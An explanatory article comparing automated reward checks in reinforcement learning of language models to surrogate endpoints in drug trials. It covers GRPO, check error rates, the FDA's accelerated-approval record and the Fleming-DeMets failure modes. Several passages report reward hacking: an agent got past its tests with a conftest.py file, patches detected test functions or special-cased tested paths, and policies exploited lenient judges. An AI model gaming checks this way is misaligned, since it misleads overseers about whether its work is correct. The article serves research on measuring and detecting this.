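# When passing automated checks stops predicting real correctness in reinforcement learning

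## Training on automated checks, and what a surrogate endpoint is

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by using an automated check to decide which outputs earn a reward. The model attempts a task, the check marks the attempt pass or fail, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the passing ones more likely. The check may be a set of unit tests for a program, a script that compares a final answer with an answer key, or a second language model acting as judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checks, credits DeepSeek-R1 with popularising the method, which most open reasoning models now use.

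Automated checks don't need a human to read the work, so developers treat a pass as a sign that the work is correct. Medicine has long made a similar substitution. Drug trials often measure tumour size or blood pressure instead of survival, which is the outcome that matters, and regulators approve drugs based on these surrogate endpoints. Some of those drugs later turned out to be useless or deadly, and statisticians developed criteria for deciding when to trust a surrogate. The same criteria are relevant to judging whether a rising pass rate in RLVR means that a model's work is getting better, means nothing, or hides a decline.

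### One training step

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how training on coding tasks runs at Amazon, where 122 training runs used 3.1 million sandboxes (isolated computing environments) in two weeks. Each task includes an issue (a written bug report or request), a code repository at a fixed version, and a set of tests. The model being trained, called the policy, runs commands and edits files in a sandbox over many turns. When it stops, the trainer extracts the changes as a patch, applies it to a clean copy of the repository in a second sandbox, and runs the tests there. The reward is usually 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

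The rule that turns rewards into learning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a cheaper alternative to an older algorithm, PPO. PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and takes their average reward as the expectation. Each attempt *i* then gets an advantage:

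Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a group size of 8 to 16 attempts per issue for coding agents. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 16 attempts per question.

Suppose an issue asks for a function that removes duplicate addresses from a mailing list and keeps the remaining ones in their original order. The policy makes eight attempts and three pass. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failing one gets −0.77. The update adjusts the policy's weights to make the passing attempts more probable and the failing ones less probable, in proportion to their advantages. To keep the change small, the algorithm limits how much an attempt can contribute to the update once its probability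 has shifted, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The process then repeats with the next batch of tasks. DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 such steps for its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 512 attempts in each.

Suppose one of the three passing attempts sorts the list alphabetically, and passed only because the lists in the tests were already in alphabetical order. Its advantage is +1.29, the same as that of the other two. One of the five failures returned the right addresses in the right order, but as a tuple instead of the required list, although either would work for this task. Its advantage is −0.77. The formula uses only the rewards, so training makes alphabetical sorting more likely and the sound tuple solution less likely.

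An attempt's advantage also depends on how many attempts in its group pass. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. If exactly one passes, its advantage is 2.65, about twice that of each passing attempt in the example. On a hard task, where passes are rare, a wrong attempt that happens to pass is therefore reinforced unusually strongly.

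### What "correct" can mean

The attempt that sorts the list is correct if the standard is passing the tests, but it violates the written specification, which required the original order. A second passing attempt keeps the order but treats Ann@example.org and ann@example.org as two people. It meets the specification as written, because the issue doesn't mention capital letters. The author would still reject it, because the goal was to stop mailing people twice.

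From here on, an attempt is "correct" if it does what the task's author intended, whether or not any check can detect it. Gupta and Joshi likewise define errors against the reward the designer intends. They point out that this still depends on what the designer chooses to value, so a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as wrong if the designer cares about valid reasoning. Defining correctness as passing the tests would mean that no passing attempt could be wrong, and defining it as meeting the specification would count an attempt as correct even if it failed in a way the author forgot to rule out.

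No instrument measures intent directly, so researchers approximate it with a larger test suite, a stronger judge or human review, all of which make mistakes. For example, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the model GPT-4o to supply the true labels for 8,000 mathematical responses. The study compared 1,000 of the model's verdicts with human ones and found near-complete agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

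### Error rates, precision and Youden's J

Take 100 attempts, 40 of them correct, and a check that makes some mistakes in both directions.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The 12 wrong attempts that pass are false positives, and the false positive rate is 12 out of 60 wrong attempts, or 20%. The 4 correct attempts that fail are false negatives, and the false negative rate is 4 out of 40 correct attempts, or 10%. The precision of a pass is the share of passing attempts that are correct, which is 36 out of 48, or 75%. Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950, is the pass rate among correct attempts minus the pass rate among wrong ones, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. J is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for a check that passes correct and wrong attempts equally often, and negative if wrong attempts pass more often.

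Precision depends on the policy as well as on the check. Keep both error rates and give the check a weak policy that is correct 10 times in 100: 9 correct and 18 wrong attempts pass, and precision falls to 33%. With a strong policy that is correct 80 times in 100, it rises to 95%. J stays at 0.7 throughout, and it ties the pass rate to correctness by simple arithmetic:

pass rate = false positive rate + J × share of attempts that are correct

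As long as the error rates stay constant and J is positive, a rising pass rate means that correctness is rising too, though the pass rate rises by less. If passes go from 48 to 62 in 100, correct attempts have gone from 40 to 60. But passes would also rise to 62 if correct attempts stayed at 40 and the false positive rate climbed from 20% to 43%.

J also determines whether a GRPO update favours correct or wrong attempts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) considers checks whose errors depend only on whether an attempt is correct, and shows that the average advantage of correct attempts then exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For the table above, the gap is 0.7 / 0.5, or 1.4. When J is 0, there is no gap and the update favours neither group on average; when J is negative, it favours wrong attempts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*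 (Zhang, 2026) reports that J is well above 0 for the weak test suites developers actually use, which accept too much but still separate right from wrong on average. However, the formula relies on the strong assumption that errors depend only on correctness. The sorted list passed because of a particular feature of the attempt, and a policy can learn to produce such features.

### Which way each kind of check tends to err

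Answer matchers extract the final answer from a response and compare it with a reference, using string rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra. Their errors are mostly rejections of correct answers. For example, a matcher may reject "3 hours" when the reference is "180 minutes". Huang and colleagues ran three popular matchers on mathematical responses and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but that they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average. The matchers rejected correct answers from stronger models more often, because the hard problems that only those models solve tend to have answers that the rules handle badly. Matchers can also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found one accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

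Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. Their usual error is to accept a wrong program, because a program can pass on the chosen inputs and fail on others. Researchers who extended existing test suites have found many such programs. Tests can also reject correct programs for reasons unrelated to the code. Yan and colleagues ran the 500 reference patches of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, under different execution conditions. Fifteen patches got different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outbound network traffic. An empty patch passed on two tasks. Amazon's pipeline now confirms before training that each task's reference patch passes and an empty patch fails. This check takes few resources and catches only the crudest faults.

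Model judges give a verdict on a response, usually with access to a reference answer. They tend to be lenient. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a judge passed 33.6% of wrong responses and failed 16.2% of correct ones, giving a J of about 0.50. A rule-based matcher on the same benchmark passed no wrong responses and failed 10.4% of correct ones, giving a J of about 0.90. Some scoring models are strict instead. On different data, AceMath-7B-RM passed 2% of wrong responses but failed 39% of correct ones. Its J of 0.59 is not far from the lenient judge's, although the two make opposite kinds of error, so J should be reported with both error rates.

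These are tendencies. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a check's errors depends more on what it compares and who built it than on its family. For instance, tests written by a language model often reject correct patches. Even a proof checker certifies only the formal statement it receives, which may misstate the intended problem.

### Surrogate and true endpoints

A clinical trial's endpoints are the outcomes it measures to compare patients who receive a treatment with patients who do not. In its guide *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the US drug regulator, the FDA, reserves the term "clinical outcome" for direct measures of whether people feel better, function better or live longer. A clinical outcome is the true endpoint, and a surrogate endpoint is a substitute that investigators expect to predict it but that is not a benefit in itself. Blood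 pressure is the standard example. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains that lowering blood pressure brings a patient no immediate benefit, but many trials have shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a trial of a new blood pressure drug only needs to show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

Trials use surrogates mainly to save time. Strokes take years to accumulate, and a trial that counts them needs many patients. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, give the example of a trial that measured blood pressure two months after patients entered, as a surrogate for stroke, heart disease, heart failure and death. Some true endpoints are also invasive or expensive to measure, or unethical to wait for. Ellenberg adds that an earlier endpoint can sometimes estimate a treatment's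 effect more precisely, because in a long survival trial some patients die of unrelated causes and others move on to further therapies, which makes the treatments harder to compare. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA approved 45% of new drugs on the basis of surrogates. Manyara and colleagues put the share of trials with a surrogate as the primary outcome at 17% to 78%, depending on the disease area and the definition.

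The FDA grades surrogates by evidence. A candidate surrogate is still under study. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data. It can support an accelerated approval, after which the manufacturer must confirm the benefit. A surrogate is validated when trials have shown that effects on it predict a specific benefit. The FDA warns that therapies that improved a validated surrogate in one setting have still proved ineffective or harmful in another, usually through effects that the surrogate does not measure. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* concludes that a surrogate is a useful concept only for a stated clinical endpoint, class of intervention and population. Similarly, the claim that a set of automated tests is good is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks, the policy and the kind of training.

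### From trials to training runs

| Clinical trial | Training run |
|---|---|
| Patient | One attempt at a task |
| Treatment | The change of policy that training brings about |
| Control group | Attempts by the policy before training |
| Treated group | Attempts at the same tasks after training |
| Surrogate endpoint | The attempt passes the check |
| True endpoint | The attempt is correct |

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the framework to a related problem in AI. Each change to a product, such as a new prompt or a model swap, is treated as a trial. The surrogate is the change's effect on an offline evaluation score, and the true endpoint is its effect on users. Schultzberg notes that Prentice's criterion, a classic test of surrogates within a single trial, does not apply naturally in that setting, because the evaluation scores outputs while the outcome is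 measured in users. Training on checks is easier to study in this respect, because passing and correctness are both properties of the same attempt. A researcher who can establish correctness for a sample of attempts can therefore examine how the two are related before and after training.

The analogy with clinical trials is weakest where it compares patients to attempts. Patients exist before they receive the drug, but an attempt exists only once a policy writes it. Training can therefore change both how many attempts are wrong and the ways in which they are wrong.

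A check can measure a policy, as a benchmark does, or serve as the target on which the policy trains. A surrogate in a drug trial is used for measurement, since its readings don't change the drug while the trial runs. Schultzberg's evaluations are also used for measurement, as are the medical benchmarks that *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) draws on the surrogate-outcome literature to improve. In RLVR, every verdict feeds back into the policy, so whatever passes becomes more common, including false positives. An error rate measured on a fixed set of attempts describes only that set, and each update moves the policy's attempts away from it.

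Huang and colleagues found that training with a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. Their judge was a small language model that checked answers a rule-based matcher had rejected. Further training on labelled examples raised its precision on a fixed test set from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct answers it recognised from 0.49 to 0.62. They then trained a policy with each version of the judge, still behind the matcher. With the original judge, the policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks peaked at 57.3%. With the more accurate judge it peaked at 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% achieved with the matcher alone, because the policy had found patterns that the judge wrongly accepted as correct answers. DeepSeek-AI had avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

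This is usually called reward hacking, which *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes as a strategy that scores highly without being the intended behaviour. Unit tests can be hacked too. One of Amazon's earlier agents got past its tests using conftest.py, a configuration file that a common Python testing tool loads automatically. The trainer now removes such files from every patch before grading.

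## What happened to drugs approved on surrogate endpoints

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious illnesses based on surrogate endpoints. Researchers have since compared many of these surrogates with the outcomes they stood for. Some predicted the outcome well and many failed, but for a large share the comparison is still missing.

### The 1992 rule

*Accelerated Approval of New Drugs for Serious or Life-Threatening Illnesses* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires well-controlled trials showing that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. If the link between the surrogate and clinical benefit is uncertain, the manufacturer must run a further controlled study, called the confirmatory trial, which should usually be under way already. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval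 to a regular one. If it fails, or the manufacturer does not pursue it with due diligence, the FDA may withdraw the approval after a hearing.

Each approval covers one indication, meaning one use in one group of patients, so a drug can lose one indication and keep others. The programme began as a response to AIDS and is now used mostly for cancer drugs. In *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022) count 278 accelerated approvals. Treatments for infectious diseases made up 65% of approvals in the first decade, and cancer treatments made up 83% in the last.

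Surrogates can also support a regular approval, which doesn't require a confirmatory trial. The law reserves this for validated surrogates, those "known to predict" benefit, as quoted in the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. But *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) points out that the FDA has given cancer drugs both kinds of approval based on surrogates with a weak or unclear link to longer or better life. The two most common are response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30%, and progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies.

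### Encainide and flecainide

The best-known failure of a surrogate came before the rule. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. The American College of Cardiology's summary *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) describes a trial of several such drugs in 502 patients who had recently had a heart attack. The investigators counted a treatment as effective if it removed more than 70% of a patient's extra beats and more than 90% of the runs in which several came together. Flecainide met that standard in 83% of patients and encainide in 70%. Placebo met it in 37%, which shows how much the number of extra beats can change without any drug. Patients on flecainide and encainide had fewer adverse effects than patients on placebo.

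The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute then sponsored a larger trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), to test whether suppression saved lives. Enrolment began in 1987, when both drugs were already on the market. According to the sponsor's description, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, every patient first took the active drugs openly. Investigators then randomised patients to drug or placebo only if they had tolerated a drug and passed the surrogate check, with extra beats down by at least 80% and runs by at least 90%.

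By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the open phase and 1,727 (75%) had been randomised. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which suppression was supposed to prevent, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an editorial of the time, reports that the finding surprised the trial's safety board. The investigators stopped this part of the study. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine,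 but the investigators also ended that comparison early because of excess deaths.

The FDA changed the labels of both drugs in April 1989. That October, its advisers voted seven to three to limit two related drugs, which CAST had not tested, to life-threatening arrhythmias (The Pink Sheet, *Lilly Decabid and Knoll Rythmol Use Should Be Limited to Lifethreatening Arrhythmias*). Encainide stayed on sale under tight restrictions until its maker dropped it in September 1991 (Los Angeles Times, *Bristol-Myers to Stop Selling Heart Medicine*, 1991). Flecainide is still in use, with a boxed warning about patients who have had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts that warning but argues that doctors have extended the result too far, to heart conditions that CAST did not study. The CAST investigators had written that they did not know whether the result applied to other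 patients.

The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is disputed. Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine* compared the toll to that of a war. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) compared national death rates from coronary disease with sales of the drugs and found no rise in the rates when sales peaked in 1987 and 1988. This analysis rules out the 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year that critics had suggested. However, national death rates are too coarse to reveal a much smaller toll, and Craig Pratt had chaired the FDA's advisory committee in 1989. The randomised comparison is far better evidence of how the drugs affected patients like those in CAST.

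### Failures under the 1992 rule

Bevacizumab (Avastin) received accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer in 2008 because it lengthened progression-free survival, though the trial had not shown that patients lived longer. In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a review for the non-profit Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) report that four confirmatory trials then failed to show a survival gain, which they link to deaths caused by the treatment. The FDA announced in late 2010 that it would withdraw this approval. Genentech, the manufacturer, appealed, and the withdrawal took effect about a year later.

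The FDA approved hydroxyprogesterone caproate (Makena), an injection to prevent preterm birth, because it seemed to reduce preterm births, which served as a surrogate for the health of the newborn. The confirmatory trial was double-blind and randomised 1,740 women. Its two primary endpoints were preterm birth before 35 weeks and a combined measure of illness in the newborns. Omae, Onishi and colleagues (2022) record the trial as a failure in *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*. Unlike encainide and flecainide, which did suppress extra heartbeats in CAST, Makena did not show even its effect on the surrogate in the larger trial, so a better-validated surrogate would not have prevented the failure.

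The manufacturer contested the withdrawal of Makena for 30 months. Besides Genentech, only Oncopeptides has also fought the FDA in this way, over the myeloma drug melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto). That case took only seven months because a 2022 act of Congress had made withdrawals faster.

Obeticholic acid (Ocaliva) shows that a drug can stay on sale while the evidence of its benefit is ambiguous. It treats primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that destroys the bile ducts, and the FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2016 based on a blood marker of liver damage. In 2024, confirmatory trials found no reduction in deaths, liver transplants or other complications. A comparison with records of untreated patients outside the trials favoured the drug, but those patients may have differed from trial participants in unmeasured ways. Some patients taking the drug had also suffered serious liver injuries.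 The FDA refused to convert the accelerated approval to full approval but left the drug on the market while it considered more data. In 2025 it found further safety problems and asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug, which it did.

For Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the FDA accepted a very small change in the surrogate, which was the level of dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. Boys with this disease make almost none, and the drug eteplirsen (Exondys 51) prompts their cells to make a shortened version. Patients with a milder form of the disease typically have 10% to 50% of the normal amount, and key FDA staff thought a drug would have to reach at least 10% before it was reasonably likely to help. In the trials, dystrophin reached less than 1%. The FDA approved eteplirsen in 2016 anyway, and according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the manufacturer, Sarepta, missed the deadline for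 confirmatory data and still sells the drug. In November 2025 Sarepta published confirmatory results for two similar drugs. After 96 weeks, patients on them showed no statistically significant advantage over patients on placebo in climbing stairs. The company still plans to seek regular approval.

The FDA gave regular approval to Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease, despite a failed trial. Treated patients gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, against 1.9 points on placebo, and the difference was not statistically significant. The FDA relied on secondary measures that the trial was not designed to test, such as the time a child takes to stand up, and it extended use to patients who could no longer walk. Several patients then died of acute liver failure. The agency demanded a halt to shipments, but later allowed treatment to resume for patients who can walk.

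The most recent withdrawal was on September 30, 2026. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that lurbinectedin (Zepzelca) lost its accelerated approval after the confirmatory LAGOON trial failed to show longer survival. It is still approved, in combination with a second drug, as maintenance treatment for small cell lung cancer. The FDA treats the evidence for each use separately, even when the drug and the type of cancer are the same.

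### How often the survival benefit appeared

It is easy to pick out individual approvals that ended badly, so the overall record matters more. Two recent studies counted how many cancer approvals led to longer survival. Elbaz and colleagues looked at every accelerated and regular approval from September 2006 to January 2023 and found 304 that rested on a surrogate. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020 until November 2024, so even the most recent had almost four years to produce survival data.

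| | Elbaz and colleagues | Naci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals on a surrogate | 304 | 90 |
| Longer survival shown | 38 | 27 |
| Tested, longer survival not shown | 109 | 30 |
| Untested or unknown | 130 | 33 |
| Withdrawn | 27, counted only here | 16, also counted in the rows above |

Only 13% of the surrogate-based approvals in the larger study have led to proven survival gains, but the other 87% includes 130 that have never had a randomised test of survival. Among the 147 that have, 26% succeeded. If every untested drug prolonged life, the share of all 304 would be 55%. For the accelerated approvals, the share is 47% among those with a known result and could be anywhere from 30% to 67% overall. An earlier analysis of approvals from 2008 to 2012, which Elbaz and colleagues cite, is often quoted as finding that 86% of surrogate-based approvals had "unknown effects on overall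 survival" or no gain. That figure also combines drugs that failed with drugs that nobody had tested.

The untested drugs are not a random sample, so we can't assume they would succeed at the same rate as the tested ones. Most of them (108 of 130) were approved on the basis of single-arm trials, which have no control group. Such trials are common for rare or advanced cancers, where a randomised trial is hard to run, and some of the drugs may work very well. But confirmatory trials of good drugs tend to finish sooner, so a long wait for results is a mild warning sign. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied accelerated approvals for cancer from 1992 to 2022 in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. They found that indications with a proven survival gain took a median of 2.2 years to reach regular approval, compared with 3.7 years for the others.

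A drug whose benefit was tested but not shown may still be useful. A trial can be too small to detect a modest gain. In some cancer trials, patients in the control group switch to the new drug once their tumours grow, which shrinks any difference in survival between the groups. Survival is also not the only true endpoint. Tibau and colleagues examined the confirmatory trials of 102 indications that the FDA had converted to regular approval and found that 34 showed a significant survival gain. Of the 35 trials with data on quality of life, 14 showed an improvement. Of the 98 trials that could be rated on a European scale combining several kinds of benefit, 46 scored high.

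Defenders of the programme prefer to count conversions. Beakes-Read and colleagues, who work at the drug company Amgen, found that by the end of 2021 the FDA had converted 139 of its 278 accelerated approvals and that 32 had ended in withdrawal. The remaining 107 were pending, 77 of them for less than 3.2 years, the median time to conversion. Conversions made up 81% of the approvals with a final outcome. The authors regard the failures as an expected consequence of giving seriously ill patients drugs early, and no programme that accepts uncertain evidence could avoid failures entirely.

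The weakness of this defence is that a conversion often rests on another surrogate. Skydel, Egilman and colleagues (2022), in *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, examined 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. For 23 of them, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its primary endpoint. Nineteen of the 22 converted drugs had a positive confirmatory trial, but for 14 of those 19 the positive result was on a surrogate. In the sample that Naci and colleagues studied, only 25 of the 51 converted indications had evidence of longer survival. A cancer drug can therefore enter the market because it shrinks tumours and gain regular approval because it delays their growth, without anyone establishing that patients live longer.

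The programme looks somewhat better when measured by patients and years of life. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access added about 76,000 years of life among people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for those aged 65 and over, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. Three of the 90 indications accounted for 68% of those years. About 45% of the patients took a drug for a use that prolonged survival, and 48% for a use that did not. For four indications, Naci and colleagues estimate that years of life were lost, although their model used survival figures from trials whether or not they were statistically significant.

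Part of what remains unknown is due to delayed trials. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a 2022 report by government inspectors, who found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials behind their original completion dates. The 2022 law let the FDA require that the trial be under way at approval, and manufacturers must now report progress every 180 days. In its draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the FDA explained that it would accept a trial as under way if it had a realistic completion date, signs of progress and patients already enrolling. More broadly, Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many of the studies the FDA orders after approval, including safety studies, were behind schedule or overdue.

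Withdrawals appear to be coming faster. Among approvals that ended in withdrawal, the median time on the market was 10.4 years for those from 1992 to 2001 and 3.5 years for those from 2012 to 2021. Some of that fall is an artefact, because Beakes-Read and colleagues stopped counting in 2021, when a drug approved in 2015 could not yet have spent ten years on the market.

### Surrogates that held up

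HIV drugs are the programme's clearest success. Of the 57 indications outside cancer that Omae and colleagues traced from 1992 to 2018, 23 were for HIV. All 47 trials behind those approvals used laboratory measures, and the main one today is viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. Most of the 52 confirmatory trials also used laboratory measures, so HIV drugs, like many cancer drugs, were often confirmed on surrogates. But 16 of those trials tested whether patients benefited, using clinical outcomes as primary endpoints. As such results accumulated, viral load became a sound basis for judging later drugs. Across cancer trials, the link between progression-free survival and overall survival is only weak to moderate, so a conversion based on progression-free survival is much weaker evidence that patients benefit.

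Blood pressure became an accepted surrogate in a similar way. Diuretics, beta blockers and calcium channel blockers lower it by different mechanisms, and large trials of each have found fewer strokes. When drugs that have little in common except their effect on a surrogate all improve the outcome, the improvement is hard to attribute to some other property of one drug.

Extra heartbeats had no such record before CAST. Doctors knew that patients with more of them died more often, and that beta blockers, which suppress some arrhythmias, reduced deaths after a heart attack. But the trial's sponsor noted that it was unclear whether beta blockers did this by suppressing arrhythmias or in some other way, and no trial had yet distinguished between the two explanations.

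The size of the effect on the surrogate is a less reliable guide. Several people interviewed by Kaltenboeck and colleagues, including drug makers, insurers and regulatory experts, said a large effect was a sign that an accelerated approval would succeed. Eteplirsen, which produced only a trace of dystrophin, fits their view. So does imatinib, an early accelerated approval that transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia. But every patient randomised in CAST had lost at least 80% of their extra heartbeats, and those who stayed on encainide or flecainide died at more than twice the rate of those who switched to placebo.

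## Ways a treatment can improve the surrogate and not the outcome

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four ways a surrogate can mislead. Fleming later explained them with examples in a talk included in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). The surrogate may not lie on the causal path to the outcome, or it may lie on only one of several paths. The treatment may affect the outcome by a path that bypasses the surrogate, or it may do harm through a mechanism unrelated to the disease. Their diagram does not include a fifth way, in which the treatment changes the measurement itself.

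Assigning a failed drug to one of these routes involves some guesswork. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* argues that direct effects of the treatment, confounding, and changes of therapy prompted by the surrogate are enough to explain why surrogates fail in cancer trials, and that the data cannot prove a more detailed biological explanation. Training runs are easier to diagnose because a researcher can read a passing attempt, run it on new inputs, and often see exactly how it passed.

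### The surrogate is not on the path to the outcome

Among pregnant women with HIV, those with more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are much less likely to infect their babies. The drug interleukin-2 raises CD4 counts, but Fleming reported that taking it late in pregnancy has no effect on transmission, because the CD4 count is not part of the mechanism by which the virus reaches the child. Doctors can still use the correlation to identify women at high risk, but it is not enough for judging a treatment.

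Surface features of an answer can correlate with correctness. An answer that states the right fact is also on the right topic, so among ordinary attempts, on-topic answers are more likely to be correct. But a policy can learn to stay on topic without learning the fact.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports this on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer, and a judge model decided which criteria an answer met. A panel of three stronger models marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not affect training. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, rewards rose sharply while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off.

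On medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge newly credited early in training and 65% of those it newly credited late in training. The study classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria across four runs, and in 21% of them the judge had accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic. The mix of errors barely changed during training, but the policy produced more answers of the kinds that the judge already accepted too easily.

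### The surrogate is on only one of several paths

Vancomycin-resistant enterococci are bacteria that can spread from the gut and cause bloodstream infections. Testing whether an antimicrobial drug prevents these infections would take more than 1,000 patients, so researchers wanted to measure instead whether the drug cleared the bacteria from the gut. Fleming pointed out that the bacteria also live on the skin, so a drug could clear the gut and still leave the patient at risk. Some bacteria might also survive in the gut at levels too low to detect, and nobody knew how long the gut had to stay clear to prevent infection. Fleming was objecting to a proposed surrogate and did not cite a trial in which it had failed.

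A test suite that covers only part of a specification has the same weakness. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, compared passing patches from the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, with the reference fixes by running both on new inputs. One patch to a registry of lexers, which split source code into its parts, loaded only 400 of the 589 lexers. Another left a service that issues access tokens without its check for a secure connection. In a second training dataset, a patch set a cookie for every subdomain of a website even when the user had chosen the setting that should prevent this. All three passed their tests. Running the code revealed the differences from the reference fixes, but language models decided which differences were real errors, with no human review.

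Judges can leave similar gaps even when the rubric is complete. A third of the wrongly credited criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues classified required two things, and the judge gave credit for meeting just one.

Patches and answers like these complete part of the task, so a rising pass rate still reflects some improvement. But the pass rate doesn't measure the untested part, which may stay the same or get worse.

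### The treatment's effect bypasses the surrogate

Chronic granulomatous disease weakens children's immune systems and leads to serious infections. Researchers hoped that gamma-interferon would help these children's bodies kill bacteria, and they considered using bacterial killing as their trial's endpoint, which would have spared half the children three placebo injections a week. They worried that this surrogate might be misleading, so they used a clinical endpoint instead. According to Fleming, the drug reduced the clinical endpoint by 70% but had no effect on measured bacterial killing, so a trial based on the surrogate would have rejected a very useful drug.

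In training, the equivalent is a correct attempt that fails the checks, like the mailing-list function that returned its addresses as a tuple. Checks also allow the opposite, an attempt that passes without solving the problem. Rajan asked a language model to write such patches for real software issues. One, for the astronomy library astropy, looked up which functions had called it and behaved differently if it found the test functions. Another, for the web framework django, applied its fix only to the file names that appeared in the test. Because the model was told to cheat, these patches show what the test suites would accept but are little evidence of what training produces. However, the coding agent's training data contained similar code, including a patch that made an exception for the exact path that the test checked.

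A patch that misses a case may still work on most untested inputs, but code written for the test's own inputs may fail on all of them, so passing the test is no evidence that such code works in general.

### The treatment has harms of its own

Trials of statins had linked large reductions in LDL cholesterol to longer survival. Researchers added torcetrapib to a statin to lower LDL further and to raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol. The drug changed cholesterol in what seemed to be the right direction, but they stopped the trial early because deaths, heart attacks and strokes had increased. Fleming put encainide and flecainide in the same category because they suppressed extra heartbeats but killed patients by some other mechanism.

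An audience member asked whether studying many kinds of treatment would protect against such surprises. Fleming replied that agreement across treatments with different mechanisms supports a surrogate, but that cholesterol had seemed to have this support until torcetrapib. Blood pressure has similar support, but the next drug could still do harm in a new way.

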